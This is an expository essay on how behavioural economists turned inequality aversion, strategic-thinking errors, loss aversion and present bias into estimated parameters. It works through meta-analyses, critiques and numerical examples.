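Nunnari and Pozzi collected 289 estimates of the two parameters from 40 articles. After adjusting for differences in precision and for articles that reported several estimates, they put the average a at 0.47, with a 95 per cent range of 0.30 to 0.64, and the average b at 0.33. A responder with an a of 0.47 rejects offers below 2.42, and the ends of the range give thresholds of about 1.9 and 2.8. An earlier version of the analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, put the average a at 0.43 using only 85 estimates, so the average changed little as estimates were added.

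Nearly all the variation among the individual estimates reflects real differences within and between studies, and very little comes from chance in who took part. About 40 per cent of the estimates of a are zero or negative, which would mean that people don't mind being behind or even like it. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that a is at least as large as b also fails in more than half of the cases where researchers estimated both.

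The estimates depend heavily on the task. The average a is about 0.83 in games, where each player's earnings depend on what others do, but 0.24 when one person chooses between ways of dividing money. A responder with the first value would reject an offer of 3 out of 10, while one with the second would accept anything above about 1.6. Estimates of b are instead lower in games, at 0.23, than in individual choices, at 0.37.

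Nunnari and Pozzi's explanation is that, in games, a measures two motives. A responder may dislike having less than the proposer, and she may also want to punish him for being mean. The equation leaves out the second motive because it includes only the final payoffs. Suppose the proposer can choose only between keeping 8 and keeping all 10. Keeping 8 is then the kinder choice, but the model predicts that the responder will react to it as she would if he could have offered her half. Rabin published a model in 1993 in which people respond to the friendliness of an action. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, review the evidence on such reciprocity separately from preferences about how money is divided.

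The average estimate of a may also be too high. Less precise estimates tend to be larger, which could happen if researchers left some low estimates unpublished. Correcting for this reduces the average from 0.47 to 0.34, or to 0.19 if we exclude the estimates whose margins of error Nunnari and Pozzi had to approximate. Nunnari and Pozzi conclude that there is no compelling evidence of selective reporting, partly because some experiments cannot produce negative values of a. That is a fair point, but using 0.19 instead of 0.47 lowers the rejection threshold from 2.4 to 1.4.

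To predict how many offers will be rejected, one needs to know how a varies across people as well as its average. In Fehr and Schmidt's original mix, the average a is 0.85, and a responder with that value would accept an offer of 3.15. But the 40 per cent of people in the mix whose a is 1 or 4 would reject it.

### Two models of strategic thinking

Fehr and Schmidt changed the model's assumptions about what people want, and economists have used the same method to change assumptions about what people believe about one another. For example, cursed equilibrium, which Erik Eyster and Rabin published in 2005, describes people who pay too little attention to how other people's actions depend on what those people know.

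Suppose half of all used cars are good, and only the owner knows whether his is. A good car is worth 10,000 to a buyer and 8,000 to its owner, while a bad one is worth 2,000 to a buyer and nothing to its owner. At a price of 3,500, only the owners of bad cars will sell, so a buyer should expect a car worth 2,000 and refuse. A buyer who ignores the connection assumes that both kinds of owner are equally likely to sell, and expects a car worth 6,000 on average. Eyster and Rabin gave this mistaken belief a weight of χ (the Greek letter chi), so the buyer expects the car to be worth

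(1 − χ) × 2,000 + χ × 6,000

When χ is 0, she behaves like the buyer in the standard model. Rabin's slides suggest 0.5 as a better value. A buyer with this χ expects a car worth 4,000, so she pays 3,500 for one worth 2,000, though she would refuse to pay 5,000. The same parameter applies to auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, and people who overlook this fact bid too much.

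In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) dropped the assumption that players predict one another correctly. In their model, step-0 players choose at random. Step-1 players choose the best response to step-0 players, step-2 players choose the best response to a mixture of steps 0 and 1, and so on. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution with a single parameter, τ (tau), the average number of steps.

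In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everybody to pick 0. If τ is 1.5, about 22 per cent of players are at step 0 and pick 50 on average. Another 33 per cent are at step 1 and pick two-thirds of that, or 33. Step-2 players think everyone else is at step 0 or step 1, in a ratio of two to three, so they expect an average of 40 and pick 27. With the higher steps included, the model predicts an overall average between 33 and 34, compared with 0 in equilibrium.

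Camerer and colleagues found that values of τ between 1 and 2 account for the results of nearly 100 games, and they suggested using 1.5 for games that nobody has tried yet. Berger, De Silva and Fellner-Röhling (2015) designed a new game to test this directly in *Cognitive Hierarchies in the Minimizer Game*. The model fits Rabin's scheme less neatly than cursed equilibrium does, because no finite value of τ gives back the standard model. In many games its predictions approach the equilibrium only as τ grows without limit.

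### Does it matter that nobody thinks this way?

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, object that these models describe a process nobody follows. Taken literally, the Fehr–Schmidt model requires a person to list every available action, calculate her payoff, envy and guilt for each, add them up and pick the action with the highest total. Behavioural economists criticise the standard model as unrealistic, yet they have made its calculations longer. They then use the traditional defence that people behave as if they were making the calculations. Berg and Gigerenzer would prefer economists to observe how people actually decide.

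Berg and Gigerenzer also find the explanation of ultimatum games nearly circular. Economists infer from a rejection that the parameter a is above zero, and then use a to explain the rejection. This criticism is fair if economists study only one game, but they can test whether a value from one game predicts behaviour in another. Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, whom Berg and Gigerenzer cite, demand that economists fix the parameters, state where the model applies and predict new data. They accuse Fehr and Schmidt of using inconsistent values for different experiments. The gap that Nunnari and Pozzi found between games and individual choices gives this complaint some support.

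Rabin admits that his models are false, as he thinks all models are. He judges them by whether they improve on earlier models without losing the breadth and precision that made those useful. By this standard, if an a of 0.5 predicts play in a game badly, that counts against 0.5 only if an a of 0 predicts better.

Rabin also asks students whether it is better to explain 8 per cent or 8,000 per cent of what is wrong with current theory. A modest extension may explain only 8 per cent of the failures, but it keeps the theory's correct predictions. A theory that explains 8,000 per cent accounts for one failure but would go wrong in 79 other situations that the current theory gets right. He sees this problem in explanations that attribute rejected offers in the ultimatum game to the difficulty of the decision, because people cope well with many equally complex tasks.

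This is a good answer for someone who only wants predictions in familiar settings. In a new setting, the process can matter. Suppose responders follow a simple rule and reject any offer below 30 per cent. In every ordinary ultimatum game, they will behave exactly like people with an a of 0.75, so data from that game cannot distinguish the two. If the game is changed so that the proposer still gets 2 after a rejection, rejecting becomes less attractive to someone who dislikes being behind. The model's threshold falls from 3 to 2.4, so it predicts that responders will accept an offer of 2.5, but people who follow the rule would still reject it.

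Fudenberg, a more sympathetic critic, thinks behavioural economics has too many theories with too few applications. An economist who wants to model mistaken inferences can assume that people misread evidence against their beliefs, expect chance events to balance out or see trends where there are none. All three may be relevant to the same problem, and she has little guidance on which to choose. Fudenberg would like economists to derive such biases from a few basic facts, such as the cost of thinking. Meanwhile, he recommends imitating the Fehr–Schmidt model and the models of loss aversion and present bias (the extra weight people give to the present). He chose these three because researchers have used each of them for many purposes, a standard close to Rabin's demand for scope.

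They disagree more about foundations. Rabin advises economists to show what human limitations explain without worrying much about their causes. Fudenberg replies, in effect, that changing one assumption can undermine another. Players in a cursed equilibrium know how often others take each action, presumably because they have learned it from experience, but he finds it hard to imagine a reasonable learning process that would leave them with a χ of 0.5. He would see a case for using the model anyway if one value of χ fitted a wide range of experiments. The model does not include learning, but bidders make the mistake less as they gain experience, so an economist who wants to predict bids in a real auction needs to know how quickly bidders learn.

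## How did loss aversion become a number?

Loss aversion entered economics in 1979, when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. They proposed that losses weigh more than equal gains but did not estimate how much more. In 1992 they estimated λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, and other researchers have since published hundreds of estimates. Researchers still disagree about its value, and some doubt that it measures an attitude to losses at all.

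### The choice problems of 1979

Kahneman and Tversky asked people, many of them Israeli students, to imagine choices between sums of money. A typical family then earned about 3,000 Israeli pounds a month. Four of the problems went as follows:

| Gamble | Alternative | Share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4,000 | Win 3,000 for certain | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4,000 | Lose 3,000 for certain | 92% |
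| 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 | Win 5 for certain | 72% |
| 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | Lose 5 for certain | 17% |

Most people avoided risk when they were likely to win and sought it when they were likely to lose. When the chances were tiny, both preferences reversed.

Another pair of problems showed that people think about gains and losses rather than their final wealth. One group imagined receiving 1,000, then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. Of this group, 84 per cent took the 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69 per cent gambled. Counting the initial sum, both groups were choosing between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

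Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. They drew a curve of how people value these gains and losses, with no numbers on its axes. The curve flattens as gains or losses grow, so the difference between 100 and 200 feels larger than the difference between 1,100 and 1,200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is loss aversion. They based the steeper slope on the observation that most people dislike an even chance of winning or losing the same sum, and on curves that other researchers had estimated, rather than on a choice problem of their own.

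### The equation of 1992

The numbers came in Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. They gave the curve a formula:

value of winning x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve flatten, so doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84 instead of 2. The 2.25 is λ. A second formula turns each probability p into a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

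When γ (gamma) is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which means that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A 5 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13, and a 95 per cent chance gets 0.79. Choosing by average winnings is the special case in which λ, γ and the exponent are all 1.

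In the experiment, a computer showed people a gamble and a list of guaranteed sums, and they marked which sums they would prefer to the gamble. A second list, with sums closer together, narrowed down the amount they found as attractive as the gamble. The next table compares the median answers for a chance of winning $100 with the values the equation gives.

| Chance of winning $100 | Average winnings | Median answer | Equation |
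|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $37 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $77 |

The fit is close except at 5 per cent, where people liked the gamble even more than the equation implies.

The participants were 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each received $25 for three one-hour sessions, whatever they chose. Most of their answers contain no information about λ. If every outcome of a gamble is a loss, λ multiplies both the gamble and the certain sum, and cancels out. Only gambles that mix gains with losses can be used to estimate λ, and the students answered six of those. In four, they stated how much they would have to win to accept an even chance of losing a given amount. The median answers were $61 against a loss of $25, $101 against $50, $202 against $100 and $280 against $150.

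These answers suggest a λ of about 2 in the simple equation, with no curve or probability weights, used for the gamble of 150 against 100. In the 1992 equation, the same answer of $202 implies a λ of 1.72. With a λ of 2.25 and the other median estimates, the 1992 equation gives a required gain of about $274, well above what the median student asked for. A value of λ therefore means little without the equation it came from, because the same value gives different predictions in another equation.

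Tversky and Kahneman wrote that they had concentrated on the qualitative patterns and fitted the equations to describe the data compactly. They also defended the flat fee, citing an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn three times their monthly income. Even at those stakes, the students valued a 5 per cent chance of winning a prize at about three times what it would pay on average. This supports the claim that people overweight small probabilities, but it is not evidence about λ, because the bets involved no losses.

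Many economists nevertheless adopted 2.25 as the standard value. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) lists two decades of financial-market studies that used it in simulations. In one of the latest, the economists noted that the estimates were almost 30 years old and came from a small number of people.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

In 2000 Rabin proved that the standard economic model cannot explain why people refuse small favourable bets. In that model, an extra dollar is worth less to a person the richer she is, so she may refuse a bet because the dollars she could win are worth less to her than the dollars she could lose. Because economists already had this explanation, it had not been obvious that they needed loss aversion.

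Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100, however rich she was. The 110 dollars just above her present wealth must then be worth less to her than the 100 just below it, so an average dollar in the upper range is worth less than 100/110, or 10/11, of an average dollar in the lower one. Because each extra dollar is worth less to her as she gets richer, the last dollar of the upper range must also be worth less than 10/11 of the first dollar of the lower range. Those two dollars are 210 apart, so the value of a dollar to her falls by at least one-eleventh every time she becomes 210 dollars richer.

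That sounds modest, but it compounds. After ten such steps, when she is 2,100 richer, a dollar is worth at most 39 per cent of what it is worth to her now. After a hundred steps it is worth less than a ten-thousandth. If we measure everything in dollars at their present value to her, even an unlimited gain is worth no more than

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

In the other direction, each dollar becomes at least a tenth more valuable for every 210 she loses. A loss of 1,680, which is eight steps, therefore costs her at least

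210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,400

So she would refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 or winning a billion. Rabin's more careful calculation lowers the loss to 1,000. Nobody behaves like this, so the value of wealth cannot explain why people refuse the small bet.

This contradiction appears only when one calculates how much aversion to large risks follows from a given aversion to small ones. The standard model predicts that people avoid risk, and they do, whether the stakes are small or large, so checking only the direction of the prediction would not have revealed the problem.

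Loss aversion doesn't have this problem. Someone with a λ of 1.2 refuses to risk 100 to win 110, but will risk 1,000 to win anything above 1,200. Loss aversion explains the refusal of the small bet only if the person considers each bet on its own. Someone with a λ of 2 also refuses the small bet, but would accept a hundred such bets if she considered them together, because the wins and losses would largely cancel out.

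The required gain is finite but still absurdly large if we assume that a person refuses the small bet only over a wide range of wealth. This answers the objection that nobody refuses it at every level of wealth. Applying the standard formula to the income from each bet instead of to total wealth avoids the theorem, but only by measuring outcomes as changes, which was the main innovation of prospect theory. Replacing only the standard way of combining utilities and probabilities is not enough, since Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to a broad class of alternatives.

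### Gains and losses compared with what?

If people value changes, a modeller has to know the reference point they measure those changes from. Tversky and Kahneman admitted in 1992 that there was no formal theory of reference points. Someone who expected a pay rise of 5,000 and gets 3,000 may feel she has gained 3,000 or lost 2,000. A modeller who can choose between the two after seeing what she does can explain almost anything.

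In 2006 the economists Botond Kőszegi and Rabin proposed that the reference point is what the person recently expected to happen. They also assumed that she cares about the money itself as well as about gains and losses. If these two concerns have equal weight, her utility is

money + gain − λ × loss

where she measures the gain or loss against her expectations. If she expected several outcomes, she compares the result with each and takes an average weighted by probability.

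Suppose someone unexpectedly offers her an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. Because she expected no gain or loss, the gamble is worth 25 + 75 − 50λ to her, and she accepts if λ is below 2. The threshold was 1.5 in the simple equation because that equation left out the 25, which is the gamble's average payoff in money.

Now suppose that she has been expecting to take the gamble all week. If she backs out, she compares getting nothing half with the 150 she might have won and half with the 100 she might have lost, which gives −75λ + 50. If she goes ahead, she gets 25 on average. There is also a one in four chance that she wins and compares this with losing, a gain of 250, and a one in four chance of the reverse, so the total is 25 + 62.5 − 62.5λ. Going ahead is better for every positive λ. With a λ of 3, going ahead is worth −100 and backing out is worth −175, so she takes the gamble,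 although she would have refused it if it had come as a surprise.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person expects only what she would actually do, and that she picks the best plan that meets this condition. A woman with a λ of 3 who can plan ahead will plan to refuse, since refusing is worth 0. Economists can therefore derive her reference point from the theory without asking her what she feels, as a portable extension should allow.

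The evidence is mixed. In 2011 Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster gave people a mug and varied the chance that they could swap it for something else. Those who expected to keep the mug were less willing to swap it, as the theory predicts. But in 2014 Ori Heffetz and John List found little sign that expectations had this effect. The results may conflict partly because people differ. Around a quarter of participants in laboratory studies behave as though gains count for more than losses, and the theory predicts the opposite reaction for them. The average effect across both groups could therefore be close to zero even if the theory were right about everyone.

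### Is the average nearer to 2 or to 1.3?

By 2017 researchers had estimated λ often enough for others to combine the results. Brown and colleagues searched for every empirical paper that reported an estimate. Their first search returned 1,547 papers, and they ended up with 607 estimates from 150 papers, 20 of them unpublished at the time. The estimates come from laboratory experiments, surveys, television game shows and share prices. The median is 1.69, and a minority of very high values pulls the average up to 1.97. About 94 per cent of the estimates are above 1.

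Brown and colleagues then gave more weight to precise estimates and accounted for the many papers that report several estimates. The published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), reports an average of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true average lies between 1.82 and 2.10. This range is for the average across studies, and individual studies and people vary much more.

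Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart got a much lower figure in 2018. As Brown and colleagues describe it, they used only published experiments with mixed gambles for which they could get the original data. They fitted one version of prospect theory, with the same curvature for gains and losses, to all the data instead of using the papers' own estimates. They got 19 estimates from 17 articles, with an average of 1.31. The margin of error extends down to about 1.1 and, if roughly symmetrical, up to about 1.5.

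The opening gamble of 150 against 100 has a threshold of 1.5, so the two averages lead to opposite predictions. Under the simple equation, a person with a λ of 1.955 values the gamble at about −23 and refuses it, while a person with a λ of 1.31 values it at about 9.5 and accepts. With the curvature and probability weights of 1992, the threshold falls to 1.32, and a person with a λ of 1.31 would be almost indifferent. A third analysis, by Nico Neumann and Ulf Böckenholt, covered 109 estimates from studies of how consumers choose brands, and its basic model gave an average of 1.49.

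Several differences could explain the gap between 1.96 and 1.31. Brown and colleagues covered far more kinds of decision. They also took each λ as originally reported, from studies that used different equations and even different definitions of loss aversion. Using different exponents for gains and losses, a common practice, makes λ depend on the currency unit. If the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a λ of 2 in dollars becomes 1.26 in cents, even though the choices are the same. Walasek and colleagues removed these inconsistencies by refitting the data with one equation. But they had to leave out every study whose data they could not get, along with studies that adjusted later questions to earlier answers, and their result rests on only 19 estimates.

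Selective publication may also matter, since an economist who finds no loss aversion may not write it up. Brown and colleagues looked for signs of this but pointed out that no method can fully detect it. The refitted average seems better for predicting choices about money, because it comes from similar choices and a single equation, though it would be more convincing with ten times as many studies.

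### Does λ belong to the person or to the question?

An average λ is useful only if λ stays reasonably constant. In 2015 Walasek and Stewart showed that they could change λ by changing which other gambles people saw. They asked people to accept or refuse a long series of gambles, each with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. In a popular version of this task, the gains go up to 40 and the losses only to 20, and people typically appear to have a λ of about 2. Loss aversion disappeared when the gains and losses covered the same range, and it reversed when the losses had the wider range.

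Their explanation is that people judge a sum by its rank among similar sums. A loss of 10 is middling when losses go up to 20, and a gain of 20 is middling when gains go up to 40. Someone who judges this way will feel that the two balance, and an economist who fits the equation will conclude that this person's λ is 2. If losses instead go up to 40 and gains up to 20, the same person will feel that a loss of 20 balances a gain of 10, and λ will come out as 0.5, even though the person's attitude to losses hasn't changed.

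Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2020 that people in the different conditions had answered different questions. If the equation is slightly wrong, fitting it to different gambles can produce different values of λ even when people would treat any given gamble the same way. In a reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* maintains that the range does affect which gambles people accept, and that estimates of λ are not a reliable measure of loss aversion. On either view, an estimate cannot safely be applied to a different set of gambles, because λ depends on the questions asked, whether through an error in the equation, as the objection holds, or a shift in people's judgements, as the reply holds.

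The size of the stakes seems to matter too, but researchers disagree about the direction. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) concludes from the work of several critics that people show loss aversion towards bets only under certain conditions, including substantial stakes. But the 25 students in the 1992 study asked for a possible gain of 2.4 times the loss when they could lose $25, and only 1.9 times when they could lose $150. Their results may differ because the stakes were imaginary.

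The way a question is asked can also produce what looks like loss aversion. A person who must either accept or refuse a bet may refuse simply because refusing means doing nothing. Collins makes the same point about the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. Economists often cite this effect as evidence of loss aversion, but inertia could also explain it.

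People also differ in how they weigh gains and losses. Jonathan Chapman and colleagues measured these attitudes in large surveys of representative samples of Americans. About half of the people were loss tolerant, weighting gains more than losses, and many accepted bets that lose money on average. Among students the share is nearer a quarter, so laboratory studies may have led economists to overestimate how common loss aversion is. Answers to the gain–loss questions were about as consistent over time as answers to questions about risk, and they better predicted behaviour outside the survey. Economists can therefore reasonably treat λ as partly a trait when comparing people who answered the same questions, though its absolute level is much less secure than the ranking of people by it.

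### Oprea's mirrors

All of these researchers assume that choices between gambles reveal something about attitudes to risk or loss. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea questioned this by asking people to value sets of boxes containing money, with and without risk. Suppose 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty. In the lottery version, a person receives the contents of one box picked at random. In the "mirror" version, she receives the average amount per box, which is $2.50 for certain. If 90 boxes contain $25, the mirror pays $22.50.

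Prospect theory, with its 1992 estimates, values the first lottery at $3.70 and the second at $17. A mirror has no risk, so there is no reason to value it at anything other than what it pays. Yet Oprea's participants overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued those with many, often as strongly as they did with the lotteries. They also showed apparent loss aversion when they could not lose. For example, anyone who turned down the mirror of the gamble of 150 against 100 would be refusing a certain gain of 25. People who made larger errors with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average winnings.

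Oprea inferred that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes people make when something is hard to value. On this view, λ measures, at least in part, how badly someone handles a calculation, and it should change with the difficulty of the task. An adviser would also have a better reason to correct for it, since people's mistakes deserve less respect than their preferences.

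Banki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed his data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and found that 75 per cent of the participants had made errors on questions that tested whether they understood the instructions. These participants often preferred an option that was worse in every respect, and did so 5 to 10 times as frequently as participants in earlier studies. The other 25 per cent mostly valued the mirrors correctly. Banki and colleagues add in their revised version that this group still valued the lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

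*New Comment on Oprea (2024)* tested the way people were asked for their valuations and found that 55 per cent gave 90 boxes of $25 a lower value than 10 boxes of $25. The others' valuations were much closer to what the mirrors paid.

Confusion can produce the pattern because careless answers land in the middle on average. Suppose 70 per cent of people value the mirrors correctly and 30 per cent pick a number between $0 and $25 at random. The random answers average $12.50. The average valuation of the mirror with 10 full boxes is then 0.7 × $2.50 + 0.3 × $12.50 = $5.50, which is above its true value of $2.50. The average for the mirror with 90 full boxes is $19.50, which is below its true value of $22.50. These errors appear even though no individual tends to overvalue small shares. The median is still correct in this example because most people answer correctly.

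Oprea answered both the comment and the blog Data Colada, which had publicised it. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, he denies that he rejected prospect theory. He argues that the theory has always described behaviour, and that economists have never been clear about what produces that behaviour. In a second response, *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, he argues that the critics' use of medians hides the errors that remain among people who understood the instructions. These errors still lean towards the pattern of prospect theory by about three to one.

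The second point is weaker than it looks, because random answers would err in the same direction. When a mirror pays $2.50, a random number between $0 and $25 is too high nine times as often as it is too low. To show that people make systematic mistakes, Oprea needs to find errors that random answering could not produce. The critics' case is also incomplete, because the quarter of participants who passed every question were probably better than most people at arithmetic. Their correct answers do not show how an ordinary person would value a mirror she had understood.

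The experiment shows that the pattern in people's valuations doesn't by itself prove an attitude to risk, because difficulty or confusion can produce it. It doesn't show how much of the pattern in ordinary lotteries comes from difficulty or confusion, since similar patterns can have different causes. Some people valued mirrors correctly but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts, which is evidence that risk itself still matters.

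### Cognitive uncertainty

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber had already proposed a more precise version of the idea that difficulty causes the pattern. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), they asked people to value gambles and then say how sure they were that their valuation was right for them. The less sure people were, the more their valuations bunched towards the middle, overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones. When Enke and Graeber made the gambles harder to understand, people became less sure and their valuations bunched more.

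In Enke and Graeber's account, a person has only a rough sense of what a gamble is worth to her, so she mixes it with a default answer that she would give if she had not thought about the problem. In its simplest form, her weight for a probability p is

(1 − s) × p + s × default

where s is between 0 and 1 and rises with her uncertainty. If s is 0, she uses the true probability. If s is 0.2 and the default is 50 per cent, she treats 10 per cent as 18 and 90 per cent as 82. An s of 0.34 with a default of 35 per cent gives 19 and 71, which matches the weights that Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives for gains.

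It would therefore be hard to tell the two formulas apart from data on choices alone, but they differ in what they predict when circumstances change. In prospect theory, γ describes how a person regards probabilities, and nothing in the equation makes it depend on how hard a gamble is to understand. In Enke and Graeber's account, s should fall when somebody explains the gamble better, and one can partly predict it by asking people how sure they are. Enke and Graeber also found similar bunching when people estimated probabilities from evidence or forecast economic variables, where attitudes to risk play no part, so their account applies more widely than a formula for gambles alone.

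It is less clear that the account can replace λ. Bunching towards the middle explains why people pay too much for small chances, but not why someone who is unsure should refuse a gamble that mixes gains and losses. If we also assume that she refuses such gambles by default, λ would partly measure how unsure she is, and it should be lower among people who are good at working out what a gamble is worth. Chapman and colleagues found the reverse in their surveys, where people who did better on tests of cognitive ability were more likely to be loss averse.

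## How did procrastination and impatience become a number?

Economists had an equation for impatience long before they had one for procrastination. They assumed that people discount the future exponentially, which means that each day of delay multiplies the value of an outcome by the same number, δ (delta). If u₀ is how good or bad today is for a person, u₁ how good or bad tomorrow is, and so on, she tries to maximise

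u₀ + δ × u₁ + δ² × u₂ + δ³ × u₃ + …

For someone with a daily discount factor (δ) of 0.9, a pleasure worth 100 today is worth 90 if it comes tomorrow and 81 if it comes the day after.

Someone who discounts this way never changes her mind merely because time has passed, which economists such as Cheung (2024) call time consistency. Each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value to her by a tenth, whether the wait starts today or next month. If in January she would rather have 120 on 2 June than 100 on 1 June, she will still want to wait when 1 June comes.

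Real people often do change their minds. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that in February almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on 1 April most of us would put the work off. They base this on common experience rather than an experiment, but by then psychologists had spent decades studying how animals and people respond to delays.

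### The parameter β

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists who worked with animals proposed hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay, where k measures impatience. An extra day of waiting matters much more when the reward is near than when it is far away, so preferences between two rewards can reverse as they approach.

Economists mostly chose a different formula because it was easier to use. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had published it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones, and in the 1990s David Laibson applied it to a single person's choices over time. It adds one parameter to the standard equation:

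u₀ + β × (δ × u₁ + δ² × u₂ + δ³ × u₃ + …)

If β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting, so it is a portable extension in Rabin's sense. If β is below 1, the person has a present bias, and everything later than now is discounted by the same extra fraction. Economists call the formula quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose a task costs 6 in effort on the day a person does it and yields a benefit of 8 the day after, and she has no other discounting, so δ is 1. When she plans the task in advance, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, and the task is worth

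β × (8 − 6) = 2β

which is positive for any β above zero. On the day itself the effort is immediate, so the task is worth

8β − 6

and she does it only if β exceeds 0.75. Two people with a β of 0.8 and 0.7 will make the same plan, but only the one with 0.8 will carry it out. The same reasoning applies to the work in April. If eight hours are eight-sevenths as unpleasant as seven, people put the work off when β is below 0.875, so O'Donoghue and Rabin's guess about "most of us" implies that most people have a β below that.

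The psychologists' and economists' formulas make different predictions when both rewards lie in the future. If an experimenter offers one reward in a week and a larger one in two weeks, β reduces the value of both equally and cannot cause a reversal, whereas hyperbolic discounting still favours the earlier one more as it gets closer. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, take the weak evidence of reversals in such experiments as support for β, but concede that few researchers have compared the two formulas directly.

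They also give an argument against exponential discounting that requires no reversal. Suppose Johnny cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounts exponentially, this compounds, and he values the same pleasure a year from now at 0.99³⁶⁵, or 2.6 per cent of its value today. Nobody is that impatient. Even if he cares only 0.1 per cent more about today, the figure is 69 per cent after one year and 2.6 per cent after ten. With a β of 0.99 and a δ close to 1, he can care 1 per cent more about today than tomorrow and still care about his old age. The argument works the same way as Rabin's calibration theorem about small bets.

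### Foreseeing one's own present bias

A person's behaviour also depends on whether she knows about her bias. In their 1999 article, O'Donoghue and Rabin call her sophisticated if she correctly predicts what she will want later, and naive if she believes she will have no present bias from tomorrow onwards.

Suppose she must give up one of the next four Saturdays to write a report. The films at her cinema get better each week, and seeing them is worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. Without present bias, she would write the report in week 1. Now let β be ½, again with no other discounting. If she is naive, she compares losing 3 now with losing ½ × 5 = 2.5 next week, and waits. In week 2 she compares 5 with 4 and waits again, and in week 3 she compares 8 with 6.5 and waits once more. She writes the report in week 4 and misses the best film.

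If she is sophisticated, she knows she would put the report off in week 3. So if she waited in week 2, she would end up writing it in week 4, and the 13 for that week counts as 6.5 in week 2. That is more than the 5 for writing it in week 2, so she would write it then. Since she can rely on herself to do that, she puts it off in week 1.

Foresight does harm when the pleasure comes first. Suppose instead that she has one free ticket and can use it for any of the four films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her:

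| Person | Writes the report in | Uses the ticket in |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Week 1 | Week 4 |
| Naive, β = ½ | Week 4 | Week 3 |
| Sophisticated, β = ½ | Week 2 | Week 1 |

The naive person holds out until week 3 because she thinks she will wait for the best film. The sophisticated person knows she would give in by week 3. That makes waiting less attractive in week 2, and therefore in week 1 as well, so she goes in week 1 and sees the worst film.

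When a task's effort comes before its reward, naivety can make even a slight present bias (a β just below 1) harmful. Suppose the effort a chore takes grows by 1 per cent a day and β is 0.98. Tomorrow's effort counts as 0.98 × 1.01 ≈ 0.99 of today's, so a naive person postpones the chore every day, and after 100 days it takes 2.7 times as much effort. A sophisticated person delays it by two days at most, because she knows that one delay can lead to another.

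Only a sophisticated person would pay to restrict her own choices, because a naive person sees no need to. With a β of 0.7, the task that costs 6 and yields 8 is worth −0.4 on the day. A fine of 0.5 for not doing it would change the decision, and a sophisticated person would agree to the fine the day before. With a β of 0.5, the fine would have to exceed 2. O'Donoghue and Rabin regard people's use of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of some sophistication, and repeated failed attempts to quit smoking as evidence of some naivety.

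Researchers have found naivety harder to measure than β, because they need to know what people expected to do as well as what they did. Cerrone (2026) reports an online experiment in which present bias led participants to choose 14 per cent fewer tasks. They had predicted a drop of 10 per cent, so they foresaw most of the bias.

### What people do in experiments

To measure β, an experimenter can ask people to choose in advance and again when the moment comes. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, asked students to divide tedious work, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. Suppose a student has 100 tasks to divide between today and next week, and each extra task is more unpleasant than the last, in proportion to how many she has already done that day. If she chose in advance, she would do 50 on each date. If she chooses today, she balances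 the last task today against β times the last task next week. Doing 47 now and 53 later would mean that

β = 47/53 = 0.89

which is the value that Augenblick and colleagues estimated, though from a more general equation and many more choices. In a companion study of choices between payments, they got 0.97. Students with more present bias about work were also more likely to want to commit themselves.

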